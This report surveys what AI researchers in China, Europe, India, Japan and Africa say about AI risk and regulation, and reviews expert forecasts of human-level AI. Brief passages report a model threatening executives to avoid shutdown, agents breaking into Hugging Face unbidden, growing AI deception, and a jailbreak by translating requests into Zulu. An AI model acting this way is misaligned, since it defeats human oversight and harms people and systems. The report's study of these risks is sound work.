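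But the companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, which many American researchers regard as the most likely way to get from AGI to superintelligence. Yao Shunyu has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In July Tang told employees of Zhipu, which uses the name Z.AI abroad, that they would focus for the next two years on systems that can improve themselves. He also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions. Tang is both one of CSET's critics and one of the most ambitious builders of AGI. These positions are compatible because he had said only that larger models might not be enough, and self-improvement is another approach.

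### Extinction warnings and the international dialogues

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Andrew Yao said that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. He added that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", because of the nature of the machines or the actions of malicious people. A year later he pointed to a test in which a model threatened company executives by email to avoid being shut down.

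Yao is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe the joint statements from these meetings as warnings that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence if people lose control of it or malicious actors obtain it. Scientists at an October 2023 meeting in Oxford called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance to prevent "unacceptable risks to humanity". Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua who advises the Chinese government, signed two of the first three statements.

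Zeng Yi signed the 2023 extinction statement and warned the United Nations Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction. He also served on the expert panel for the first full *International AI Safety Report*, to which Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser. CSET counts both men among the critics of language models. Zeng, at least, doubts that today's models will become general AI but is still seriously worried about systems that might.

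The statements show that well-connected Chinese scientists are willing to sign a warning alongside foreign colleagues, but not how many others agree. Singer and colleagues describe the people behind these efforts as a small but powerful group whose position is still in the minority in Chinese AI policy.

That group nevertheless launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, as a counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. The association is a coalition of existing universities and laboratories, including BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its main job is to represent China abroad. When Singer and colleagues studied it in June 2025, it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own. It did not test models as the British institute does, though some of its members did. Safety comes before development in its English name but after it in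 its Chinese name, and Singer and colleagues suspect that the founders were addressing two audiences.

Some of the same concerns reached government guidance in September 2025, when two bodies under China's internet regulator released the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Experts from research institutes, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the framework, which covers nearly 30 risks. It recommends removing sensitive material from training data to keep terrorists from learning about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. To guard against loss of control, it recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages and have "circuit breakers" for emergencies. Although Chinese companies release many open-weight models, the proposals on them are much vaguer and amount to a call for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another.

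In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) think the framework is aimed mainly at Chinese regulators and developers. The regulator released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations a week later, and the first version had already led to technical standards, some of which are now in force. But the framework is not binding. They note that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and that the government still gives development more weight than risk.

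### Two surveys and two misreadings

Zeng Yi and a colleague at the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing surveyed 1,032 people between May and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. They asked about "strong AI", meaning AI that matches or surpasses people in everything they can do. In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023), they report that 77% wanted people to develop it and 68% thought it would pose an existential risk. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% held both views. Only 29% of respondents worked in AI, and many of the others probably found the questionnaire through friends on the messaging service WeChat.

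The survey also included 63 people with honours from Chinese scientific bodies, who gave similar answers, with 79% wanting strong AI and 72% seeing an existential risk. Together, these figures suggest that many respondents held both views and didn't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists. However, the risk question covered only whether strong AI posed an existential risk, so someone who saw a tiny chance of disaster could have answered yes.

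The honoured scientists also estimated how intelligent *autonomous* AI, which adapts to its surroundings as an animal does, could become by 2030. About 27% thought it wouldn't exist by then. Another 21% expected it to match a fruit fly at most, 16% a rat and 5% a person. They answered when few people had used a capable language model, and their answers concern an ability that chatbots largely lack.

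Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, misread this survey as showing that around 90% of respondents expected strong AI only after 2120, which makes the respondents sound far more sceptical than they were. The most popular date was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Zeng and Sun had added up everyone who chose "after 2120" or any earlier date and got 89%. Their presentation partly explains the mistake. They compared their total with a foreign survey in which the 90% mark for AI scholars fell around 2109, and inferred that Chinese researchers expect strong AI later. But "after 2120" has no upper limit, so their total doesn't correspond to any year.

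Fu cites a survey dated 12 March 2023 as evidence that most Chinese experts view the development of language models negatively, and he calls this scepticism the prevailing consensus. Zeng and Sun's report has the same date and comes from the same centre, but it has no results on language models and finds large majorities in favour of strong AI. If this is the survey Fu means, it does not support his claim of a consensus.

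Corvino and Li ran their own poll in April 2024. They questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, whose graduates often go on to influential careers. Students are not experts, and these two universities don't represent young people in China. The results are still useful because the questions cover both expectations and policy:

| Question | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 7% |
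| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% |
| AI will be developed safely without US–China cooperation | 26% | 61% |
| Developers worldwide should pause large-scale AI for at least six months | 35% | 43% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 64% |

At least 65% of respondents must have both expected more good than harm and wanted government regulation. These views are compatible, since a person can believe that AI will be beneficial because the government will regulate it. The pause had much less support than regulation in general. Corvino and Li report a similar pattern in another survey, by the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, where 27% supported a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 and 91% wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance.

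### The debate from June to November 2026

In June 2026 WIRED published *I Met With China’s Top AI Experts. They’re Freaking Out, Too*. The writer had attended a conference in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, with sessions on topics from recursive self-improvement to humanoid robots. Experts told the magazine that competition without cooperation could lead to cybersecurity disasters for both China and the United States. But Semafor attributes the warning that AI doesn't need "a Chernobyl moment" to a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The headline is therefore a poor measure of how alarmed Chinese researchers are as a whole.

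Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July. DigiChina's *Forum* interprets his appearance as a sign of how important AI had become to the government. He said AI should always remain under human control, then objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security, a reference to American limits on chip exports. People could quote the first point as evidence that China supports precaution, or the second as evidence that it is a rival determined to catch up.

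After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed such American calls as "fearmongering". Some engineers at China's leading laboratories said an existential threat seemed distant because the technology was still so young, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. She added that Chinese researchers don't have the same habit of assessing AI's effects on society.

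The engineers estimate that their models are months or more behind American ones. That offers little reassurance, because if the American models are dangerous, theirs may soon be too. In August Zhipu said it had matched the ability of Anthropic's Mythos system to find security flaws. The lag explains why a Chinese engineer might not have seen alarming behaviour yet, but it leaves little time to prepare for it.

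Officials also differed in the risks they emphasized. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay about AI's dangers. Thorbecke writes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen put threats to social stability first, such as deepfakes and influence operations, followed by cyberthreats, and didn't mention extinction. The next day the internet regulator published the 2026 edition of its safety framework, which notes that AI is increasingly capable of deception. The previous year's edition had described a future AI that might become self-aware, copy itself and compete with people for control.

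In mid-November the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may see it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

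### What public statements reveal under political limits

Chinese researchers generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines in public, and some repeat messages that officials have told them to promote. *Qiushi*'s warning will make it safer for them to discuss extinction, but it will also make what they say about it harder to interpret. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that experts have considerable freedom on questions the leadership has not yet settled, and that what they choose to say about those questions gives some indication of what they believe.

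The date of a statement therefore helps show whether it reflects a researcher's own view. In 2015 Huang wrote about machines surpassing people, and Zhang complained about uncontrollable neural networks before ChatGPT. Yao warned about a new species shortly before the Party leadership made AI safety supervision one of its goals in July 2024. None of them was simply repeating an established line. A researcher's statement today that people must keep control of AI is much weaker evidence of their own view, since Xi says the same.

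Most of the statements by Huang, Zhou and Zhang were in Chinese and addressed to people in China, so they were probably not meant to persuade foreigners that China cares about safety. By contrast, *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, an account of a visit by foreign experts in May 2026, cautions that the hosts were doing their best to make a good impression. *The Beijing News* then used the visit to suggest that foreign experts had seen proof of Chinese innovation.

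Scientists may also have personal motives, such as a wish to be seen among the world's far-sighted experts. How they use their own money and staff is a better guide to their views. Shanghai AI Laboratory's research supports Zhou's claim to take safety seriously, while BAAI's record gives less support to Huang's. Five of the language-model critics in CSET's study have also put their names to papers on safety. Tang has promised money for both AI self-improvement and safety, so it is too early to judge him this way.

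Silence from Chinese scientists is harder to interpret, because any who agreed with Amodei had good reason to keep quiet after the foreign ministry dismissed calls for a slowdown. Earlier, in February 2026, a commentator from the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, had interviewed Zeng about the 2025 superintelligence statement. China Daily published the interview in *Superintelligence development* (2026), with "Better slow than sorry" in the headline. The state press was therefore willing to print a case for caution, at least at that point.

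Political pressure can affect anonymous surveys too. The students in Corvino and Li's poll gave their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment, and their support for regulation and for cooperation with the United States matched government policy. But fear may not explain those answers, because American polls have also found large majorities for regulating AI. The students also ranked surveillance or loss of privacy first among the risks of AI more often than any other risk, and someone trying to please the authorities would be unlikely to give that answer.

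## What researchers in Europe, India, Japan and Africa say

European researchers can contradict their leaders more safely than Chinese researchers can. In November 2025, dozens of scientists told the president of the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, to retract a statement she had made about AI. European researchers are also divided over the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. In India, Japan and African countries, where few organizations build frontier models, researchers more often argue about who gets to use AI, on what terms, and who decides how safe it has to be.

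### A forecast in a budget speech

In May 2025 European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued for a more flexible EU budget. Officials had designed the current budget in 2019 and 2020 and committed 90% of the money in advance. Back then, she said, people thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year", according to the text published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce.

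The Irish Council for Civil Liberties published the scientists' reply on 10 November. Its 73 signatories came from Europe, Britain and North America, and from psychology and sociology as well as computer science, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). The Commission had eventually disclosed that its evidence consisted of statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang. The signatories called these "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", according to the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), which quotes the letter. They wanted von der Leyen to retract the claim and the Commission to check what companies say about their products and get independent scientific advice, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*.

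In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a Commission spokesperson answered that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress had outpaced older forecasts and that planners should prepare for several scenarios. That is a good argument for a flexible budget, and von der Leyen could have made it in May without giving a date.

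She named 2026 as the year, and at least in mathematics her forecast has held up better than the signatories probably expected. They were still right about the evidence, because the word of three executives with products to sell is a poor basis for a public forecast, even one that turns out well. But they also complained that the claim lacked "formal proof", which nobody can supply for any forecast, including one that human-level AI is far away.

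More than 200 people had signed by 17 November. That day, in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) described the harm they think such speculation does. Kris Shrishak works at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, and Abeba Birhane runs a laboratory on AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin. They object to an "AI first" policy under which organizations consider AI in every strategic decision. They think this policy imposes AI on people whether or not the AI is any good.

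Some of the costs listed in the letter are modest. The Commission's own generative AI project should cost about €7 million over three years. According to the letter, the project runs on cloud contracts for which the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024, but most of that money presumably paid for other things. Electricity is a more serious concern. The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and 48% of the electricity around Dublin in 2023. If governments plan for AGI and it doesn't come, people nearby will still be living with the data centres. Whether the data centres are worth building anyway depends on how useful more ordinary AI turns out to be, which the letter doesn't address.

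### Letters for and against loosening the AI Act

The AI Act regulates both AI models and their uses. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most advanced ones must also deal with dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Separate rules cover high-risk uses, including hiring and welfare.

Researchers who favour precaution have concentrated on the rules for models. In June 2025, while the EU was finishing a voluntary code that shows developers how to comply with them, Hinton, Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu and more than 40 academics and organizations wrote to von der Leyen. They warned that the main developers had "drastically scaled back transparency" and tested new models less rigorously, according to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*. They wanted compulsory testing by outsiders and 100 people in the Commission's AI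 safety unit. They also argued that if the developer of a model doesn't have to make it safe, the start-ups that build products on it will have to do more of that work themselves.

The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine model developers on 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, another group of researchers and campaigners sent it a letter urging it to use these powers "with confidence and resolve" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Bengio, Russell and several members of the European Parliament signed the letter, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organizations behind the letter, wanted regulators to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She warned them not to neglect biological risks or loss of control just because nothing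 had visibly gone wrong yet.

By then the Commission's AI safety team had 38 people. The Commission had asked for another 38 for its whole AI Office. Even if all of them joined the safety team, it would have 76 people, short of the 100 that Hinton and the others had wanted a year earlier.

In 2025 the European Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that would, among other changes, delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. It argued that companies were still waiting for the technical standards they needed to comply. That July, 52 organizations, experts and academics had already opposed any delay in an *Open letter* published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. CADE's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard* describes how, early in 2026, more than 50 organizations and experts defended an article that requires companies to publicly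 register any system they judge not to be high-risk even though it belongs to a category the law treats as high-risk. Without the register, outsiders would have trouble finding out which companies had used this exemption. In April, EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026), from 41 organizations and experts, asked the EU to reject the whole package, partly because it went far beyond the technical changes the Commission had promised.

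They lost, and the rules for most high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months late, while those for high-risk AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The rules for models took effect on time. Europe is therefore enforcing rules for the technology before the rules for many of its uses, which is close to the reverse of what Andrew Ng recommends. The delayed rules would cover a welfare system like the one Amsterdam abandoned.

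Other European researchers want fewer rules and more money. In an earlier open letter, *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*, companies, researchers and institutions warned that Europe would lose access to open models because of regulators' inconsistent decisions. On 18 November 2026 a group called The54 asked EU leaders for a dedicated AI budget from 2028 to 2034. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, started the initiative. LeCun signed it, along with the leading machine learning researchers Bernhard Schölkopf and Sepp Hochreiter. The signatories also want binding cuts to red tape, one set of company rules across the EU, and research institutes with permanent funding, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026).

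Their letter is weak evidence of opposition to the AI Act. Most of its demands concern money, markets and talent, and Rzeczpospolita's *„Lista 54”. Czołowi naukowcy i przedsiębiorcy wzywają Brukselę do inwestycji w AI* reports that the signatories want simpler rules without giving up the protection of safety and fundamental rights. Sankowski's group also invited the signatories personally and then closed the list, so the letter doesn't show how widely its demands are supported. The letters defending the Act are also limited evidence of researchers' views, because many of their signatories are campaign groups.

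Professional bodies have had narrower concerns. In January 2026, Informatics Europe, which connects more than 50,000 researchers, responded to the Omnibus with *Recommendations for the EC Digital Omnibus Package on AI and Data*, aimed at protecting academic research and teaching.

Both sides dislike depending on American companies. Shrishak and Birhane complain that the Commission takes its forecasts from American executives and its computing from Amazon and Microsoft. The54 calls for the EU's existing IT budgets to favour European suppliers of AI.

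### India's guidelines and the man who led the committee

Researchers were directly involved in India's AI policy. According to the Press Information Bureau, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology set up a committee in July 2025 to write AI guidelines, and told it to draw on existing laws and look at what other countries were doing. Gandhi notes in *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* that the committee's chair was Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist who heads the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. The ministry released the guidelines on 5 November 2025, three months before India hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi.

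One of the seven principles in India's AI governance guidelines is "innovation over restraint", which puts responsible innovation ahead of caution, other things being equal. *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a commentary by the law firm AZB & Partners, presents this as the deliberate focus of the whole document. But ICAI, the Indian accountants' institute, reports that a speaker at the launch summed up the guidelines' spirit as "Do No Harm". The two slogans are compatible as long as India's ordinary laws address the harms.

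A critique in The Wire doubts that they will, and objects that the guidelines rely on existing laws and voluntary self-regulation even where the state itself uses AI in welfare and policing. The guidelines are weakest here, because a customer who dislikes a company's chatbot can use another one, but a person whose welfare payments are stopped by a faulty system cannot switch to another provider. Other things are seldom equal between that person and the state. The guidelines also have no legal force of their own. *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* (Matthan, 2025), written by a lawyer on the committee, stresses that they are recommendations and that the government will decide what to do with them.

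Ravindran's views are more cautious than the slogan. In September 2026 he agreed that the world was in many ways building the engine of AI first and the brakes later, according to DT Next's *Building bigger AI models sans safety systems worrying*. He worries about agents that give tasks to other agents and act in the outside world, and he thinks even one death from an AI system's unintended action would be too many. He would limit what such systems can do, partly by using small models built for one purpose. He also thinks that companies should disclose serious incidents and that the public needs safeguards beyond companies' voluntary promises.

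That same month, Ravindran dismissed talk of doom as a Western narrative in an interview with Warrier (2026), *AI Can Disrupt Jobs, Not Doom Humanity*, and said the West wanted to "keep scaring others away from using AI" to protect its lead. But the calls for a slowdown that autumn were about developing frontier models, and the companies behind them were still selling AI to anyone who would buy it, so they would lose sales by scaring customers away. His suspicion makes more sense if the warnings lead governments to restrict who may build or download powerful models, since countries without their own would then have to keep buying from the leaders.

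His biggest fear is that people will "rush to deploy it before AI is ready", which he thinks is already happening. He also asks what economic value superintelligence would have. He suggests that investors could agree to fund only AI that directly benefits people, and points out that scientists haven't gone ahead with human cloning just because they could. Although he calls warnings of doom fearmongering, his position is close to the 2025 superintelligence statement that Hinton and Russell signed. The main difference is that they fear losing control of superintelligence, while he sees no clear purpose in building it.

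Ravindran rejects extinction warnings partly because people would have to make many decisions before AI could do anything drastic. There is no "clean path from AI development to human extermination", he told Warrier (2026), in *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'*. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about power. This is reasonable for systems that wait for approval, but less reassuring for agents like those that broke into Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI had decided that they should.

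Other Indian researchers are more alarmed. Prathosh AP of the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru became widely known in 2026 for a classroom talk about what people have left to offer when AI can do the work. Aravind (2026) interviewed him about it in *‘A civilisational crisis’*. Such a crisis could happen even if AI stays under human control and works exactly as its makers intend.

### Japan's law and its researchers on long-run risk

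Yutaka Matsuo, a deep learning researcher at the University of Tokyo, has chaired the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council since 2023. The council helped prepare the AI law that Japan passed in May 2025, which is mainly meant to promote AI. The law created a national AI headquarters under the prime minister and calls for companies to cooperate with the government, but it contains no fines. When AI infringes people's rights, officials can investigate and advise the company responsible. Beyond that, the government relies on existing criminal, privacy and copyright law.

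Matsuo has ties to Japanese researchers who think about superintelligence. He was among the leaders of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit that aims to create general AI modelled on the brain, when it started in 2015. Hiroshi Yamakawa, who leads the Initiative, also belongs to the AI Alignment Network, which promotes alignment research in Japan. In his work on what he calls "post-singularity symbiosis", Yamakawa considers the possibility that people won't be able to keep control of a superintelligence, and asks how they could still survive alongside it.

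Most researchers who favour precaution would see that as planning for the failure they want to prevent. It makes more sense for a researcher in Tokyo than for one in San Francisco, because researchers in Japan have little influence over whether an American or Chinese company builds superintelligence. Similarly, Japan's law can encourage Japanese firms to use AI, but it gives officials no way to stop a foreign developer from training a dangerous model.

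### African arguments about language, labour and safety

Birhane, who grew up in Ethiopia, wrote in 2020 about the "algorithmic colonization" of Africa. She argued that foreign technology companies present their products as remedies for poverty while crowding out local products and bringing in assumptions from elsewhere. She is concerned with who designs the systems and who profits from them, so more access to AI wouldn't answer her complaint.

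Africans speak around 2,000 languages, and most have little written material online for a model to learn from. A free chatbot isn't much use to a farmer if it handles their language badly. In 2019, African researchers founded Masakhane, a network that builds translation systems and text collections for African languages, so that the people who speak a language can decide what a system in that language should do.

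Poor language coverage is also a safety problem. In 2023, computer scientists at Brown University translated harmful requests into Zulu and gave them to GPT-4. The model refused almost all of the requests in English but complied with about half of them in Zulu. Developers have had three years to fix this weakness, but the experiment still shows how a company can test a model carefully in English and know little about how it behaves for millions of people who use other languages.

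Making AI safer for users may harm the people who do the work. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI build a filter that would keep such material out of ChatGPT. If "safety" refers only to what a model does to its users or to humanity as a whole, the filter is a success and any harm to the workers is ignored, which is one reason African researchers care about who defines the word.

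Some African researchers also study catastrophic risks from AI. In Nairobi, the legal scholar Cecil Abungu leads the ILINA Program, which supports them. Far fewer people are paid to do this work in Africa than in the countries that build frontier models.

### Who pays for delay?

Researchers in poorer countries often argue that delaying AI would harm their countries more than rich ones. A patient in Boston who can't use an AI diagnostic tool can see a doctor, but in a district with hardly any doctors, the tool may be the only way to get a diagnosis. Ravindran compares AI to the steam engine and told The Indian Express (*An expert member of the world's first global scientific body on AI*) that it would be "awful" if developing countries missed out on its benefits because they lacked the capacity to regulate it. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing*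 said in October 2026 that because India isn't advancing the frontier of AI, using AI more widely and dealing with the consequences are more pressing for the country than a slowdown.

The argument is strongest against measures that cut off access to models. A country with no frontier lab depends on open-weight models or on foreign companies choosing to sell there, so a ban on open models would hurt it more than it would hurt the United States. A pause in developing new models would leave the existing ones available, and hospitals in poor countries have barely begun to use those. A pause would still do some harm, because new generations of models tend to make a given level of ability cheaper, which matters most to poor people.

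The reply is that a catastrophe would also harm countries that didn't cause it. Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), an opinion column whose title refers to the Indian principle of non-violence, argues that "India cannot be a bystander to superintelligence". As things stand, Indians would share fully in a disaster but have little say in the decisions that led to it, and most of the profits from taking the risk would go elsewhere.

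An invented example shows how the two arguments compare. Suppose a six-month pause delayed medical tools that would have saved 50,000 lives in India, which has about 1.4 billion people. Counting only deaths, the pause would be worth it for India if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 28,000 (50,000 divided by 1.4 billion). That is a small reduction, but nobody knows whether a pause would lower the chance at all, and it might help a less careful developer catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this kind of calculation altogether.

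A country with little AI industry can still influence developers if it has enough customers. The EU does this when it requires American companies to follow the AI Act. If a small country tried this, companies might stay away, and Ravindran expects them to prefer places with friendlier rules. He is also wary of every country insisting on its own data centres, because only a few can afford them. Countries in Asia and Africa that can't write strong rules of their own risk becoming "digital colonies", he says. He therefore wants all countries to agree on a minimum set of rules, much as they have with treaties against chemical and biological weapons. With common rules, companies would have less to gain by avoiding any one country.

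The United Nations has given these countries a voice but little power. Ravindran is the only Indian on its 40-member scientific panel, which reports to a forum open to every government. The members serve as individual experts and don't recommend policy. Ravindran hopes governments will base their decisions on the panel's reports but says there is "no guarantee". He also notes that anything the UN does needs the agreement of all its members, so the United States or China could block a rule that everyone else wanted.

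### How little the surveys cover

None of the surveys discussed so far was designed to measure what AI researchers in India, Japan or African countries think. Grace and colleagues treat Asia as a single group when they compare regions, so a Chinese majority could hide a different view among Indian or Japanese researchers.

European figures for single countries aren't much more reliable. The only national group in Müller and Bostrom's poll was the Greek AI association. Even if its 26 respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error on an evenly split yes-or-no question would have been about 19 percentage points. The low response rate makes the true uncertainty larger.

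Letters and interviews can't show how common a view is among researchers, because they come from people who wanted to speak or whom journalists chose to ask. Ravindran, for example, led the drafting of an innovation-first policy and still thinks AI isn't ready, but he says he speaks only for himself, and his remarks don't show how many Indian researchers agree with him.

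## How far off is human-level AI? Expert forecasts and their record

Ravindran thinks people are deploying AI before it is ready. The AI Impacts surveys and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) are two large projects that have collected researchers' forecasts of when AI will match human workers. The best-known forecasts from both are for around the middle of the century. Some of the shorter-range forecasts can now be checked, and in coding and mathematics, AI has mostly reached the predicted milestones early.

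### What AI Impacts asked

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues emailed researchers who had published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. They offered everyone $50 because a pilot had shown that payment brought in more replies. In the invitation, they described the survey only as being about the future of AI progress, since a fuller description might have attracted people with strong opinions.

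Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond to the survey as the average invitee, and the share of people working in industry was only 61% as high among respondents as among non-respondents. Most of the characteristics that Grace and colleagues checked had no significant link to people's forecasts, so these differences in response probably had little effect on the forecast dates.

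In the survey, Grace and colleagues asked two groups of people different questions about human-level AI. One group forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other forecast the full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it, so the dates don't predict when people will lose their jobs. The survey produced 1,714 usable forecasts for HLMI and 774 for FAOL.

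| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50% year for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in little more than one year. The obvious explanation for the larger shift is the release of ChatGPT between the last two surveys. Respondents also dated dozens of specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and those forecasts moved only one year earlier on average. Most of these tasks were already expected within a few years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, researchers seem to have changed their minds more about AI as a whole than about specific tasks.

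Grace and colleagues also made an indirect estimate by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level ability their own field had covered since they joined it, then projecting that pace forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, or 2042. This method assumes a constant pace, although 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and only 17% said slower.

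AI Impacts does not appear to have published results from a 2024 survey. The 2023 results were published in a journal in October 2025, so they look more recent than they are. Everyone who contributed to the 2047 forecast answered before reasoning models or coding agents were in general use.

### Why similar questions give dates 70 years apart

In the 2023 survey, the forecast year for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was 69 years later than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the gap exceeded 60 years in all three surveys. Yet FAOL should arrive at about the same time as HLMI, or earlier, because jobs consist of tasks, and a machine that can do every task better than people can presumably also do every job better. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the forecasts are so far apart.

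Two differences in the questionnaire may help explain the gap. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those asked about FAOL could allow for wars or other setbacks. Before giving their forecast, the people asked about FAOL also had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just been thinking about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all of them. These extra questions seem likelier to account for most of the gap, because a researcher would have to expect a very long disruption to add 70 years.

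The way a question asks for probabilities matters too. Half the respondents saw fixed probabilities and supplied the years: in how many years would there be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI? The other half saw fixed years and supplied the probabilities: how likely was HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years? Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, lists the median answers:

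| Milestone | Respondents supplied the years | Respondents supplied the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20, 90% within 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 10% within 40 years, 50% within 70, 90% within 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

When asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of arriving, the median respondent said 20. When asked instead for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years, the median respondent said 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. Grace and colleagues assigned the wordings at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents are very unlikely to explain the gap.

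Grace and colleagues found the same effect in all three surveys but don't explain it. A likely reason is that each wording suggests part of the answer. Asking when the chance of HLMI will reach 90% implies that it will probably happen and leaves only the date open, whereas asking about the next 10 years lets a doubtful respondent write a number close to zero. Analysed separately, the first wording gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years and the second within 34 years. The published figure of 2047 combines the two.

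Adamczewski combines the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). His estimate gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He prefers that people quote the range from 2048 to 2103 rather than a single year. Respondents disagreed widely. For 2048, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. One large group thought FAOL by 2080 or 2100 was nearly impossible and another thought it was nearly certain, so an average reflects few respondents' views.

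Combining the two forecasts into one figure at least stops people from choosing the answer they prefer. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor (FAOL). Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Readers who see the HLMI date of 2047 have therefore usually not seen the FAOL date of 2116. But combining the answers doesn't make them consistent. If the same researchers would say 2047 or 2116 depending on what they had just been asked to think about, many of them may not have a settled view of the date.

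### LEAP's panel and its date for AGI

LEAP is meant to fix several of these problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three rounds, in which 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology, co-wrote the paper.

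LEAP panelists answer five or six questions a month and explain their reasoning. The organizers specify in advance how they will judge each outcome, which lets them pay prizes for accuracy. AI Impacts paid respondents $50 regardless of how careful their answers were. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a LEAP round, while Grace and colleagues estimated that the AI Impacts survey took 16.

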